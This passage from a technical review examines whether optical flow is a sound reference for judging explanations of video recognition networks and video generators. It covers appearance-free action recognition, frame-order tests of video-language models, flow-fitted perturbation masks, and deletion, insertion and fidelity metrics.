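| KITTI 2015 | 11.48% | 47.64% | 30.65% |
| Middlebury | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
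| Recognition accuracy on UCF-101 | 81.97% | 85.65% | 84.88% |

FlowNet2 was the most accurate estimator on three of the four flow benchmarks but gave the worst recognition. Zhu suggests that end-point error doesn't measure whether an estimator preserves motion boundaries or removes background motion. Poor boundaries alone can't explain the result, because Zhu also describes FlowNet2's boundaries as very crisp. FlowNet2 may also be less accurate on UCF-101 than on the benchmarks, because it learned from synthetic videos. MotionNet had the advantage of training on UCF-101 itself.

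These results count against assuming that a more accurate flow field is closer to the information a network uses. They don't show that TV-L1 is a better reference for heatmaps, because an estimator that smooths away background movement could help a classifier while producing a less accurate flow mask.

### Videos with movement but no appearance

Ilic and colleagues removed appearance from all the videos in UCF-101 and kept the movement, the opposite of freezing a clip. They filled the first frame with random coloured noise, used RAFT to calculate the flow between successive frames of the original video, and moved the noise along that flow. Where a moving object uncovered part of the background, they filled the gap with the original noise. Each frame looks like random noise, but the action becomes visible when the video plays. Their image network was 1.1% accurate on single frames of these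 videos, about the same as guessing.

Eleven video architectures were trained on the ordinary videos and, separately, on the noise videos. Accuracy on the 101 actions fell from 81.5% to 58.2% for X3D-M, a 3D convolutional network, and from 82.9% to 39.8% for MViT, a video transformer. On the five similar actions, ten people got 89.8% of the noise videos right, compared with 71.5% for the best of the 11 architectures. A new network that also received optical flow reached 90.8%.

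So video networks can learn actions from movement alone, though usually less well than from ordinary video. To find out what they learn when appearance is also available, Kumar and Giese (2026), in *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, trained networks only on ordinary videos of the five actions and tested them on two kinds of appearance-free video. One was the noise version. The other used sparse dots that followed the flow, disappeared after eight frames and reappeared elsewhere, which made the body harder to separate from a still background. Guessing would give 20% accuracy.

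| Tested on | Ordinary video | Moving noise | Moving dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| TimeSformer (video transformer) | 93.9% | 24.0% | 20.5% |
| MViTv2 (video transformer) | 100% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| DINOv3 (image transformer, frames averaged) | 80.7% | 24.1% | 20.3% |
| X3D with ordinary frames | 95.5% | 24.9% | 19.7% |
| X3D with optical flow | 76.9% | 67.6% | 60.9% |

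The video transformers did hardly better on the appearance-free videos than DINOv3, which processes each frame separately. TimeSformer and MViTv2 couldn't apply whatever they had learned about movement to noise. The X3D network that received flow did much better, so the appearance-free videos contained enough information to recognise the actions.

The transformers may still have used movement in ordinary videos. They might, for example, detect a rising arm-shaped edge and fail when there is no edge. Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026), in *Better, But Not Sufficient*, found evidence of this sort of dependence. They trained decoders to read the direction of an object's movement from networks' internal activity. On natural videos, the decoders worked better for networks trained on video than for networks trained on still images. On appearance-free versions of the videos, the network decoders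 fell to chance, while decoders for activity recorded from the visual cortex of two macaques still worked.

The four cases in the table are therefore not fully separate. A network may respond to movement only when a familiar object is moving, and then neither movement nor appearance alone explains its decision.

### Tests of video-language models

*Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) tested video-language models, which answer written questions about a video, on 451 videos of moving noise. In most of these, the noise inside the shape of a word or object moved in the opposite direction to the noise around it. People identified the contents 98% of the time, while every model, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0%. Training two of the models on 400 such videos didn't help.

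The researchers then calculated optical flow with Farnebäck's method and drew the motion boundaries onto the frames. Accuracy rose to 51.5% for Qwen2-VL-7B and 59.1% for GPT-4o. The models could use the motion that flow detected only after it was drawn onto the frames. The newest models in this test date from 2025, so the zero scores may not apply to current ones.

Newer models still get many answers right without using the order of the frames. *Video-Index* (2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B on 51 benchmarks. With shuffled frames, the median result was 96% of the same model's accuracy on the full video. *What Happens When* (2025) found that a small and a large version of LLaVA-OneVision also did well on shuffled frames. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL scored slightly higher with shuffled frames, 0.251 compared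 with 0.245 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though recognising emotions might seem to depend on how an expression changes.

These results may reflect the questions more than the models. A model that can follow movement doesn't need to when a single frame contains the answer. The questions in *TimeBlind* (2026) are meant to require the whole sequence, and GPT-5 performed at about chance level on them when it received one frame or shuffled frames.

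In *Watch, Don't Glance*, Hanif, Khan and colleagues (2026) created a similar test from computer-drawn videos, with questions such as which way a gear turns or where a hidden cup went. They compared accuracy on the full video with accuracy on the last frame alone. A score of 0 means no better than always choosing the most common answer, and 100 means perfect.

| Model | Full video | Last frame only |
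|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.2 | 15.6 |
| Molmo2-8B | 26.0 | 19.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.9 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 22.3 | 7.6 |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 11.8 | 10.2 |

Three of the models lost 14 to 15 points when shown only the last frame. Hanif and colleagues take this as evidence that the models use motion, but this test also removes everything that was visible in earlier frames. Shuffling the frames is a stricter control because it keeps all of them. Gemma-4-31B lost 10.1 points under shuffling, so most of its gain from video seems to depend on frame order. The smaller Gemma-4-12B lost only 1.5 points.

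Training can change how much a model relies on frame order. In *ORDO* (2026), shuffling or reversing the frames of a test called TOMATO lowered the scores of ordinary models by about 9 points and those of models trained with order-dependent supervision by 24 to 30 points. Shuffling pairs of neighbouring frames while keeping each pair intact recovered only about 1.5 points. The models were therefore using order mainly over spans longer than a single pair of frames, whereas optical flow describes the movement within one pair.

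None of these tests measured heatmaps, but they show that reliance on movement can differ greatly between models, and between tasks for the same model. A given flow precision score therefore can't mean the same thing for every model and task.

### When overlap with flow is informative

Flow is most useful as a reference on tasks that a network can solve only by using movement. On ordinary videos, a low score can mean that the heatmap is wrong or that the network relied on something that wasn't moving. When appearance can't provide the answer, static bias can't explain a low score, so the score is a better test of the heatmap.

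The noise videos of Ilic and colleagues nearly meet this condition. X3D-M gets 58% accuracy on them across 101 actions, so it must be using changes between frames. A heatmap of that network should highlight moving voxels more often than chance, at least in clips where the camera is still.

These videos would also remove two weaknesses of flow precision. First, a heatmap could no longer score well merely by following edges, because an edge detector would respond to noise all over the frame and its flow precision should be close to the base rate. Second, errors in RAFT's estimates would matter less. If RAFT wrongly estimated that a wall moved by two pixels, the noise there really would move by two pixels in the new video. The arrows used to make the video are therefore a nearly exact record of its movement. The main exception is shifts of less than half a pixel, which have no effect because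 the researchers moved whole pixels without blending them.

Not every noise video would work. In the word and object videos of Upadhyay and colleagues, the shape and its surroundings both move and differ only in the direction they move, so the flow mask covers the whole frame and every heatmap scores 100%.

Some relevance on still voxels would also be legitimate, because a still background helps outline a moving body. One network that Kumar and Giese tested, which measures motion directly from changes in brightness, scored 66.8% on moving noise but only 24.5% on moving dots. Either it depended on the steady background, or the flickering dots disrupted it.

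Pauses can also be informative. In *It's a Matter of Time*, Davison, Hao and Sevilla-Lara (2026) trained two similar networks with inputs of the same size, one on the tracks of points on an object and the other on pixels. The track network recognised actions better, and its accuracy kept improving until the clips were about 40 frames long, while the pixel network's accuracy levelled off much earlier. If a gesture is a movement, a pause and another movement, the pause may help to identify it even though the flow is zero then. A faithful heatmap might therefore score well below 100% on a task that depends entirely on movement.

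For ordinary videos, researchers could select clips where the network's behaviour shows that it needs more than one frame. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) counts a question as motion-dependent for a model if the model answers correctly from the full video but not from a single frame. With four possible answers, a model that guesses both times would meet this definition on about 19% of questions (0.25 × 0.75). The definition also includes questions where the extra frames help only by revealing another object. Requiring the model to fail on shuffled frames too would exclude many of these cases.

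Flow is also useful for judging heatmaps meant to show only motion, such as those from selective relevance, because they should leave the tennis court dark even if the network has a static bias. But if the network used no motion, the correct heatmap would be empty and its flow precision undefined, while a method that wrongly highlighted the moving player would score close to 100%. Researchers would need to freeze or shuffle the clip to find out whether the heatmap should highlight anything.

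## What changes when an explanation is fitted to flow

Freezing part of a clip can produce an explanation as well as test one. Vasu and colleagues search for the frames a network needs by replacing the others with still copies. For one dataset, they also reward the search for choosing frames with a lot of optical flow. In a comparison on 50 clips, the frames chosen without this reward tended to have slightly less flow than the rest. Adding the reward made the explanation agree better with flow and do better on one of the two main faithfulness tests, but worse on the other.

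### Choosing pixels and frames

A network that labels a clip "put down plate" may have recognised the plate or the downward movement. To separate the two, Vasu and colleagues fit two masks to each clip. The appearance mask, M_a, gives every pixel in every frame a value from 0 to 1, and the motion mask, M_m, gives each frame a single value. "Pixel mask" and "frame mask" would be less misleading names, because a frame can matter for what it shows as well as for what moves in it.

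Each clip has eight frames. The software heavily blurs the pixels outside the pixel mask. It also drops every frame whose value in the frame mask is 0.5 or less, and fills the gap with a copy of the nearest kept frame. In a clip that one network labelled "pour water", the mask kept only the fourth and seventh frames, which show a hand working the tap above a pot. The network then received this sequence:

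| Position in clip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame shown | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The copies remove all movement within each run of identical frames, but the network still receives frames from before and after the jump between runs. Vasu and colleagues chose copying because black frames look unlike the training videos, shuffled frames create false movement, and blended frames contain faint traces of the original frames.

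The search adjusts both masks 500 times per clip to keep them small while keeping the network's original prediction probable. It builds on STEP, a method from Li, Wang and colleagues' *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation*. STEP looks for a small part of the clip that preserves the prediction. It uses one mask for space and time together, and its size penalty pushes the mask to fill a fixed budget. The newer method penalises only masks that exceed the budget.

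On two datasets of kitchen videos, the networks predict a verb and a noun separately. The verb's probability is meant to guide the frame mask, and the noun's the pixel mask. But the noun's probability also influenced the frame mask, and at the end of the search its influence was typically 1.23 times as strong as the verb's.

The third dataset, Something-Something V2, has 174 actions with a single label each, such as pushing something from left to right. With no separate verb to guide the frame mask, Vasu and colleagues added a penalty for disagreeing with flow:

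L_flow = 1 − cos(M_m, φ)

Here φ lists the flow magnitude of each frame, calculated with Farnebäck's method and divided by the largest value in the clip. The cosine is the dot product of the mask values and φ, divided by the product of their norms. The penalty is zero when the mask values are proportional to the flow.

This penalty also affects how many frames the mask keeps. Suppose all eight frames have the same flow, as they might if someone stirs a pot at a steady pace or the camera pans. If the mask keeps k frames, the cosine is √(k/8). Keeping two frames gives a penalty of 0.5, and keeping all eight gives zero. In such clips, the penalty favours keeping all eight frames, even if the network's prediction doesn't depend on all of them.

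### Deletion, insertion and fidelity

Changing the input and recording the network's response can show whether the network needed the chosen frames, which flow can't. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two such tests for image heatmaps. The deletion test removes pixels from most to least relevant and tracks the probability of the predicted class. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in the same order. Each test's score is the area under the curve of that probability against the fraction of pixels changed, from 0 to 1. With a good heatmap, the probability falls early under deletion, giving a low score, and rises early under insertion, giving a high one.

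Suppose a network gives "tennis swing" a probability of 0.9. Removing the most relevant quarter of the pixels lowers it to 0.3, and removing half lowers it to 0.1, where it stays. Joining these points with straight lines gives a deletion score of 0.25. A heatmap that produced a steady fall from 0.9 to 0.1 would score 0.5.

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted tests that didn't depend on human annotations. When heatmaps are compared with a box drawn around a car, one that highlights the road scores lower, even if the network used the road to recognise the car.

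Vasu and colleagues test pixels and frames separately. For frames, they start with the pixel mask already applied, then freeze or unfreeze frames in the order given by the frame mask. They also calculate two fidelity scores:

- F+ is the share of clips in which the network keeps its original label when it receives only what the mask selects.
- F− is the share of clips in which the network changes its label when it receives only what the mask leaves out.

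Higher is better for both scores. Their symbols are not standard. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) uses the plus sign for the score based on removing the highlighted part.

An explanation can do well on one fidelity score and badly on the other. If a plate is visible in all eight frames, one frame may be enough to preserve the label "plate", but removing that frame changes nothing because seven others remain. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that two closely related scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that choosing between such scores means deciding what the explanation is meant to establish. A mask might be meant to contain enough evidence for the label, or evidence that the network can't do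 without.

### The comparison on 50 clips

Vasu and colleagues ran the search on 50 Something-Something V2 clips, with and without the flow penalty. They used TSM, an image network adapted to exchange information between neighbouring frames. All scores below are for the frame mask.

| Measure | With flow penalty | Without flow penalty | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with flow | 0.37 | −0.212 | neither |
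| Insertion | 0.334 | 0.186 | higher |
| Deletion | 0.152 | 0.096 | lower |
| F+ | 0.465 | 0.175 | higher |
| F− | 0.613 | 0.647 | higher |
| Frames kept | 67.1% | 37.7% | neither |

Without the penalty, the frame mask doesn't follow flow. Its correlation with flow is weakly negative, though one would expect a positive correlation if the network needed the frames with the most movement. One would also expect movement to matter in Something-Something V2, since many of its labels differ only in what happens to an object.

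The network may still have used movement. To tell a push to the right from a push to the left, it could compare a frame from before the push with one from after it. The object is at rest in both frames, so they have little flow, but together they show which way it moved. Frames from the middle of the push have more flow but may be blurred or show a hand covering the object.

The deletion scores suggest that the network relied more on the frames chosen without flow. But a low deletion score can also mean that the masks left the network with too little evidence. The frame test begins with the pixel mask already applied, so if the label's probability is already near zero, the area under the curve will be tiny whatever the order of the frames. Vasu and colleagues saw this when they weakened the penalty that stops the pixel mask from highlighting dropped frames. The deletion score fell to 0.026,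 which looks excellent, but the insertion score was only 0.042. They warn that a low deletion score alone is not evidence of a good explanation.

Something similar may have happened, to a lesser degree, in the search without flow. Its masks preserved the network's label in only 17.5% of clips, and its insertion score was low. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score partly corrects for a low starting probability. The difference is 0.182 with the flow penalty and 0.090 without it, so the masks fitted to flow do better on this combined score.

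The search without flow does slightly better on F−, but the difference of 0.034 amounts to less than two clips out of 50. The difference in F+ is about 14 clips, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

The results also depend on which clips are in the sample, or on some setting that differed between experiments. For their main results, Vasu and colleagues used the flow penalty on 200 clips from the same dataset with the same kind of network. The frame mask kept only 22.1% of frames, with an insertion score of 0.25, a deletion score of 0.11 and an F+ of 0.13. These results are closer to those of the 50-clip search without flow than to those of the search with it. Without knowing why, it is hard to attribute the contrast in the table to flow.

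A different experiment varied the strength of the flow penalty on 20 clips. If fitting to flow simply made the deletion score worse, the strongest penalty should have produced the worst score.

| Strength of flow penalty | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.297 | 0.133 | 0.164 |
| 1 | 0.397 | 0.193 | 0.204 |
| 1.31 (used elsewhere) | 0.395 | 0.209 | 0.186 |
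| 2 | 0.421 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| 5 | 0.373 | 0.168 | 0.205 |

Deletion gets worse up to a strength of 2 and then improves. Repeating the search from different random starts changed scores on this dataset by up to 0.062 (one standard deviation), so some of these differences may be noise. Still, insertion and deletion tend to rise and fall together in the table, and mask size could be a common cause.

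### How much of the difference is size

The frame mask kept an average of 5.4 of the eight frames with the flow penalty and 3.0 without it. Keeping more frames makes it easier to preserve the label, even if the extra frames are chosen at random.

Vasu and colleagues measured the effect of mask size with artificial masks. They filled part of each mask with the positions that a gradient heatmap ranked highest and the rest with random positions. They then enlarged the mask from 5% to 60% of the clip while keeping the ratio of the two fixed.

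| Share of mask from top-ranked positions | Insertion, 5% mask | Insertion, 60% mask | Deletion, 5% mask | Deletion, 60% mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.282 | 0.328 | 0.268 | 0.236 |
| 50% | 0.303 | 0.444 | 0.252 | 0.224 |
| 90% | 0.314 | 0.505 | 0.242 | 0.218 |

Mask size affected both insertion and deletion scores, but it affected insertion more. Enlarging the masks improved insertion by 16–61% and deletion by 9–12%. A large mask of mostly random positions had a higher insertion score than a small mask of mostly top-ranked positions (0.328 vs. 0.314). The large mask also did better on deletion, but only by 0.006.

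They also give a mathematical argument. Suppose two masks rank positions in the same order, but one covers a share a₁ of the clip and the other a larger share a₂. If the extra positions raise the network's confidence at a rate of at least σ, the larger mask's insertion score is higher by at least ½σ(a₂ − a₁)². With shares of 20% and 60% and a rate of 0.5, the minimum difference is 0.04. But the proof assumes that nothing outside the smaller mask raises confidence until the whole clip is restored. This is hard to reconcile with its other assumption, that the extra positions raise confidence, so the experiment is better evidence than the proof.

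Mask size could therefore explain part of the higher insertion score with the flow penalty. It's less clear whether size explains the worse deletion score, since larger masks had slightly better deletion scores in the artificial experiment. When Vasu and colleagues instead let the search keep more frames on EGTEA, one of the kitchen datasets, the deletion score got slightly worse, from 0.267 to 0.283, possibly because the extra frames diluted the ranking.

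Another experiment on EGTEA produced nearly the same pattern without using flow. For 50 clips, the researchers replaced the separate verb and noun objectives with a single blended one. The frame mask grew from about 27% to 36.3% of frames, insertion improved from 0.703 to 0.778, and deletion worsened from 0.234 to 0.285. Fitting to flow is therefore not the only change that can produce a larger mask with better insertion and worse deletion.

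Researchers disagree about which test to trust. Vasu and colleagues use deletion as their main measure because insertion favours large masks. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) also prefers deletion, because it starts from the real image and changes it only slightly in the early steps. But deletion can fail to penalise an overly large mask. Singh and colleagues found that two masks for the same image had the same deletion score, 0.118, although one covered about 25% of the image and the other about 89%.

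Li and colleagues instead preferred insertion to deletion after checking both tests on two video networks and three datasets, including Something-Something V2. They reasoned that a reliable test should rank explanation methods similarly from clip to clip and rank real heatmaps above random ones. Deletion did much worse than insertion by this standard, and on average it rated random heatmaps above Grad-CAM. Removing scattered patches can sharply reduce a network's confidence even when a person can still easily recognise the scene, so Li and colleagues stopped using deletion.

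That objection applies less directly to the frame test, which copies whole frames and leaves no scattered holes. But copying frames makes the clip freeze and then jump, which is also unlike normal video. Neither test is reliable enough to be decisive when the two disagree, as they do in the 50-clip comparison.

A fairer comparison would keep the same number of frames each time. For example, it could keep the three frames ranked highest by the mask fitted to flow, the three ranked highest by the mask fitted without it, the three with the most flow, and three chosen at random. If the frames with the most flow preserved the label no better than random ones, flow would be a poor guide to which frames the network's prediction depends on.

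Because φ has one number per frame, even a clear result would apply only to differences between frames. The correlations of 0.37 and −0.212 don't predict whether a heatmap's highlighted voxels would lie on moving objects.

### Washing without movement

On EGTEA, where the search used no flow, Vasu and colleagues looked for verbs that the network seemed to recognise without movement. They grouped 200 clips by predicted verb and looked for groups with few kept frames and high confidence.

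| Predicted verb | Average confidence in verb | Average frames kept, out of 8 | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash | 89.5% | 0.8 | 5 |
| Cut | 84.9% | 1.4 | 10 |
| Move around | 77.6% | 1.5 | 4 |
| Close | 87.5% | 1.7 | 3 |

For "wash", the network's confidence stayed at about 90% although the mask kept an average of 0.8 frames per clip. There were only five clips, so the mask kept four frames in total and none in at least one clip. The network may recognise washing from the sink and the running water, which would be an example of static bias.

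When the mask keeps no frames, the copying formula still fills each position from one of the other frames, favouring nearby ones. Different positions may receive different frames, so some movement could remain. Vasu and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis and propose testing it directly by freezing the clip on its most informative single frame. If the network recognises washing from appearance, its confidence should hardly change.

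Flow precision could easily miss this kind of shortcut, because running water and scrubbing hands both move.

A flow penalty could also have hidden the shortcut. Washing is a fairly steady movement. In a clip with equal flow in every frame, a mask that keeps one frame of eight has a penalty of 0.65, while a mask that keeps all eight has a penalty of zero. The penalty would have pushed the search towards keeping more frames, and "wash" might no longer have stood out.

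### Moving a patch along the flow

Optical flow can help build an explanation without rewarding it for highlighting movement. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues, 2022) starts from a method that covers part of the input with a patch and records how far the class score falls. In a video, a patch that stays in one place may cover a runner in the first frame and an empty track in the fifth, so the paper uses flow to move the patch along with whatever it covers.

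For a clip of 16 frames at 112×112 pixels, the method places 196 points on the first frame, eight pixels apart, and covers a 16×16-pixel patch around each. Each patch follows its point along the optical flow from frame to frame, and the covering stops if the point leaves the picture. The method also combines each patch with the three whose paths are most similar, measured by the cosine between their displacements, so that together they can cover a whole person.

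Flow determines which voxels the patch covers together, and the network's response determines how relevant they are. A patch over a tennis court stays in place, and if the network recognises tennis from the court, covering it lowers the score. The heatmap can then highlight the court, since the method does not assign relevance to the player just for moving.

Uchiyama and colleagues tested the heatmaps on UCF-101 with deletion and insertion. An earlier version of the study, *Visually explaining 3D-CNN predictions for video classification with an adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis* by Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues, compared the same two kinds of patch. R3D and R(2+1)D are both 3D convolutional networks.

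| Version and patch | R3D deletion | R3D insertion | R(2+1)D deletion | R(2+1)D insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, fixed patch | 0.149 | 0.631 | 0.204 | 0.658 |
| Earlier, moving patches | 0.155 | 0.671 | 0.180 | 0.702 |
| Extended, fixed patch | 0.160 | 0.585 | 0.225 | 0.644 |
| Extended, moving patches | 0.158 | 0.646 | 0.182 | 0.688 |

The moving patches scored better on insertion in every comparison. On deletion, they helped for R(2+1)D but made little difference for R3D. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flow, because the fixed patch lasted for only half of the frames, while a moving patch lasted for the whole clip unless it left the picture. A still patch of the same size and duration would be a better control. Combining patches had little effect, since a single moving patch in the earlier version had an insertion score of 0.662 on R3D, compared with 0.671 for combined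 patches.

Uchiyama and colleagues also used the pointing game, with boxes around the people performing the actions. On R3D, the share of hits rose from 52.2% with the fixed patch to 68.2% with moving patches. The rise was smaller in the earlier version, from 65.9% to 73.3%. This test measures plausibility, since the network might not have used the person. They also replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, which destroyed the heatmaps. The explanation therefore depends on what the network learned and not only on the flow.

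### Why flow shouldn't then judge the result

If a method fits its explanation to flow, agreement with flow mainly shows that the fitting worked. A frame mask copied from φ would have a flow penalty of zero and a correlation of 1 for any network. The change from −0.212 to 0.37 in the 50-clip comparison measures how strongly the penalty influenced the masks. Vasu and colleagues use it that way, and judge the explanations with deletion, insertion and fidelity.

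Using the same flow for the penalty and the score also hides errors in the flow. If Farnebäck's method detects movement whenever the lights flicker, the penalty will favour flickering frames, and the score will count them as correct. Scoring with another estimator, such as RAFT, would expose some of these errors, but the penalty would still bias the explanation towards movement, even if the network did not use movement.

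Scoring the moving patches with flow would be less circular but still unfair. A fixed patch that covers a runner and then an empty track gives both the same relevance, which lowers its flow precision. A patch that follows the runner avoids this by design, so its flow precision could be higher even if the network responded to the runner's clothes rather than the motion.

The same problem arises when researchers fit explanations to other scores. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) generates formulas for heatmaps and selects them by their results on evaluation metrics. Singh and colleagues train a small network to produce heatmaps that do well on the score they propose. Both methods should do well on the scores they were fitted to, so support for their explanations has to come from other measurements.

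The deletion and insertion tests aren't fully independent of Vasu and colleagues' method either. The method searches for masks that keep the label probable under blurring and frame copying, and the tests use the same alterations. Vasu and colleagues also tuned the search settings on separate clips to get good deletion and insertion scores. This may have helped their method in comparisons with others, such as on Something-Something V2, where its frame deletion score was 0.11 and the closest competitor's was 0.39. It matters less for the comparison with and without flow, because both searches used the same alterations.

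This overlap is also less serious than scoring a flow-fitted mask with flow, because deletion and insertion still depend on how the network responds. One could measure how much of the agreement with flow does not depend on the network by running the search on a copy of TSM with random weights. If the resulting masks also had a correlation near 0.37, the penalty alone could explain the agreement.

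## Comparing motion maps from video generators with flow and with other references

Some researchers look for motion inside networks that generate videos rather than label them. *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* uses optical flow to check whether parts of a generator follow moving content, and flow is a fairly direct test of this. Flow is less suitable for checking a map of one named motion, such as "walking", because it marks everything that moves. Jun, Kang and colleagues (2026) produced maps of this kind in *I’m a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps* and had a language model score them.

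### Turning attention into arrows

A video diffusion transformer generates a video by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. It treats the video as a grid of patches, which exchange information through components called attention heads. In each head, a patch has two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The better its query matches another patch's key, the more information it takes from that patch. CogVideoX-5B, one of the generators Jun and colleagues studied, has 42 layers with 48 heads each, for a total of 2,016.

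A head that follows movement should match the patch showing a tennis ball in one frame with the patch showing it in the next. For frames f and f′, the strength of every possible match is

M = softmax(Q_f K_f′ᵀ / √d)

Q_f contains the queries from frame f, K_f′ contains the keys from frame f′, and d is the length of each list. The softmax turns each patch's matches into positive weights that add up to 1. The displacement map then gives each patch i an arrow to its strongest match:

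D(i) = g(argmax_j M(i, j)) − g(i)

Here g converts a patch's number into its column and row. If the ball is in column 10, row 6, and its strongest match is in column 12, row 6, the arrow points two patches to the right.

These arrows are too coarse to show a shift of a few pixels. For CogVideoX, Jun and colleagues give a grid of 30×45 patches, so each patch covers about 16×16 pixels of a video 480 pixels high. The attention-heads paper reports trouble with small movements, such as changes in the shape of a mouth.

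Before using flow, the paper sorts the heads into motion heads, whose attention links corresponding positions in different frames, and spatial heads, which mostly link patches within a frame. It compares each group's arrows with RAFT flow, using directional alignment and Pearson correlation. Motion heads agreed with flow better than spatial heads on both measures, in CogVideoX and in a second generator, Wan.

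Comparing the maps with flow adds information that attention patterns alone don't provide. A head that linked only identical positions across frames would have an attention pattern that looks right even though it tracked no motion, but its map would give every patch an arrow of length zero. Spatial heads, however, are a weak baseline. They mostly match patches within a frame, so their strongest match in another frame may be little more than noise.

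Flow suits this comparison because the arrows and the flow are meant to measure the same thing. If a ball moves two patches to the right, an arrow pointing left is wrong, regardless of how the generator uses it. By contrast, the relevance shown in a classifier's heatmap has no correct value that can be calculated from the video. Camera movement is also less of a problem, because when the camera pans, the patches showing a wall shift across the frame, and a head that matches them correctly should agree with the total flow.

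Even perfect agreement would show only that a head encodes displacement. To test whether this information is useful for generating motion, the paper used its method HALO, which makes a new video copy the movement in an existing one. HALO adjusts the new video's starting noise until the new video's displacement map resembles the original's. The motion fidelity score measures how closely the new video follows the original movement.

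| Heads used for the displacement map | Motion fidelity |
|---|---|
| Motion heads | 66.2 |
| All heads | 63.1 |
| Spatial heads | 53.6 |

The gap between motion and spatial heads is large, but motion heads outperform all heads combined by only 3.1 points, which is small compared with the effect of HALO's other settings. Using 15 optimisation steps instead of 12 lowered the score to 56.0. On another set of videos, considering five possible matches per patch instead of four lowered the score by 3.0 points. If the researchers tuned these settings for motion heads, the comparison may slightly favour those heads.

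The paper also perturbed the motion heads as part of a technique for steering generation. Motion dynamics improved by 15%, but image quality also improved by 14% and aesthetics by 8%, so the heads evidently affect more than motion.

Displacement maps can also be wrong, because attention may link patches that merely look alike. In one case, a moving object disappeared from the new video and the background took on its movement. HALO reduces such errors by preferring matches between patches with similar meanings, but this can copy the original movement too closely. In one video, a penguin walked like a bear. The paper notes that such videos can get higher fidelity scores because they follow the original movement more strictly.

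Attention can even replace flow as the source of a motion mask. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Action from Egocentric Observation for World Simulation*, copy hand actions from first-person videos into new scenes. They use the lengths of attention arrows to decide how strongly each area should follow the original:

weight = s^γ × (1 − m) + m

Here s is the arrow's length, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, m is the minimum weight, and γ controls how strongly the mask favours fast areas. With γ = 2 and m = 0.2, an area with s = 0.5 gets a weight of 0.4 and a still area gets 0.2. This mask avoids the hard threshold of a flow mask, but it depends on the generator's own attention, so it would be a poor independent check on an explanation of that generator.

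### Finding one named motion

In one of Jun and colleagues' test clips, a man juggles a football while another man walks around him. A map for "walking" should highlight only the walking man. A flow mask would include both men and the ball, so a map that wrongly highlighted only the juggler could have a flow precision of 100%.

A correct map can also score poorly against flow. The researchers tested one motion word per clip, and the only word listed for a clip of a boy preparing to jump is "standing". A map that correctly highlighted the boy might have a flow precision close to zero.

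To make a map, Jun and colleagues add noise to a video and run the generator's denoising steps on it. In each frame, they find the patch whose query best matches the key for the chosen word. They compare this patch's features with those of the other patches, and the similarities form the map. When they tested the matching with object names, the best-matching patch was on the right object about 95% of the time.

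The final map, called IMAP, averages over selected layers and heads. The researchers assume that heads involved in motion have features that differ clearly between frames. They measure this with the Calinski–Harabasz index, treating each frame's patches as one cluster:

index = [B / (F − 1)] / [W / (P − F)]

B is the variation between the frames' averages, weighted by the number of patches in each frame. W is the variation within frames, F is the number of frames and P is the total number of patches. Suppose a head gives each patch a single number, with values of 1 and 3 in one frame and 7 and 9 in the next. Then B is 36, W is 4 and the index is 18. If the next frame's values were 2 and 4 instead, the index would be 0.5. Jun and colleagues keep the five heads with the highest index in each selected layer.

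A head can have a high index without responding to movement. A head that only recorded each frame's position in the clip would separate the frames perfectly, even if nothing moved. Jun and colleagues therefore compared the index with the language model's score for how well each head's map located motion. Over 1,500 maps from individual heads, the correlation was 0.60, so a straight-line fit accounts for 36% of the variation in the score. The correlation was 0.59 for clips with moving cameras.

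### Scores from a language model

The main test used 504 clips from MeViS, a dataset for finding objects in videos from descriptions of their motion. Another model, Qwen3-VL, wrote the captions, listed the motions and labelled the camera movement. The researchers kept only clips with a still camera. The clips covered 150 motion words.

The judge was OpenAI's o3-pro. For each clip, it received one image with 12 frames, their heatmaps and the heatmaps laid over the frames, and a short description of the scene. It gave five scores from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for CogVideoX-5B. Cross-attention maps use the match between word and patch directly, and ConceptAttention compares the features of words and patches.

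| Criterion | Cross-attention | ConceptAttention | IMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights the moving parts | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Highlights them when they move | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Matches the described action | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Leaves other areas dark | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Has clean, connected shapes | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

IMAP also did better on HunyuanVideo, scoring 0.55 to ConceptAttention's 0.36. In a separate test on the smallest version of Wan, it only tied with cross-attention, at 0.43. On 225 clips with moving cameras, IMAP averaged 0.50 and ConceptAttention 0.35.

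The size of IMAP's lead on CogVideoX-5B depends heavily on using exactly five heads per layer.

| Heads used per layer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.47 |
| Top 3 | 0.49 |
| Top 5 | 0.62 |
| Top 10 | 0.49 |
| All 48 | 0.46 |
| Random 5 | 0.44 |

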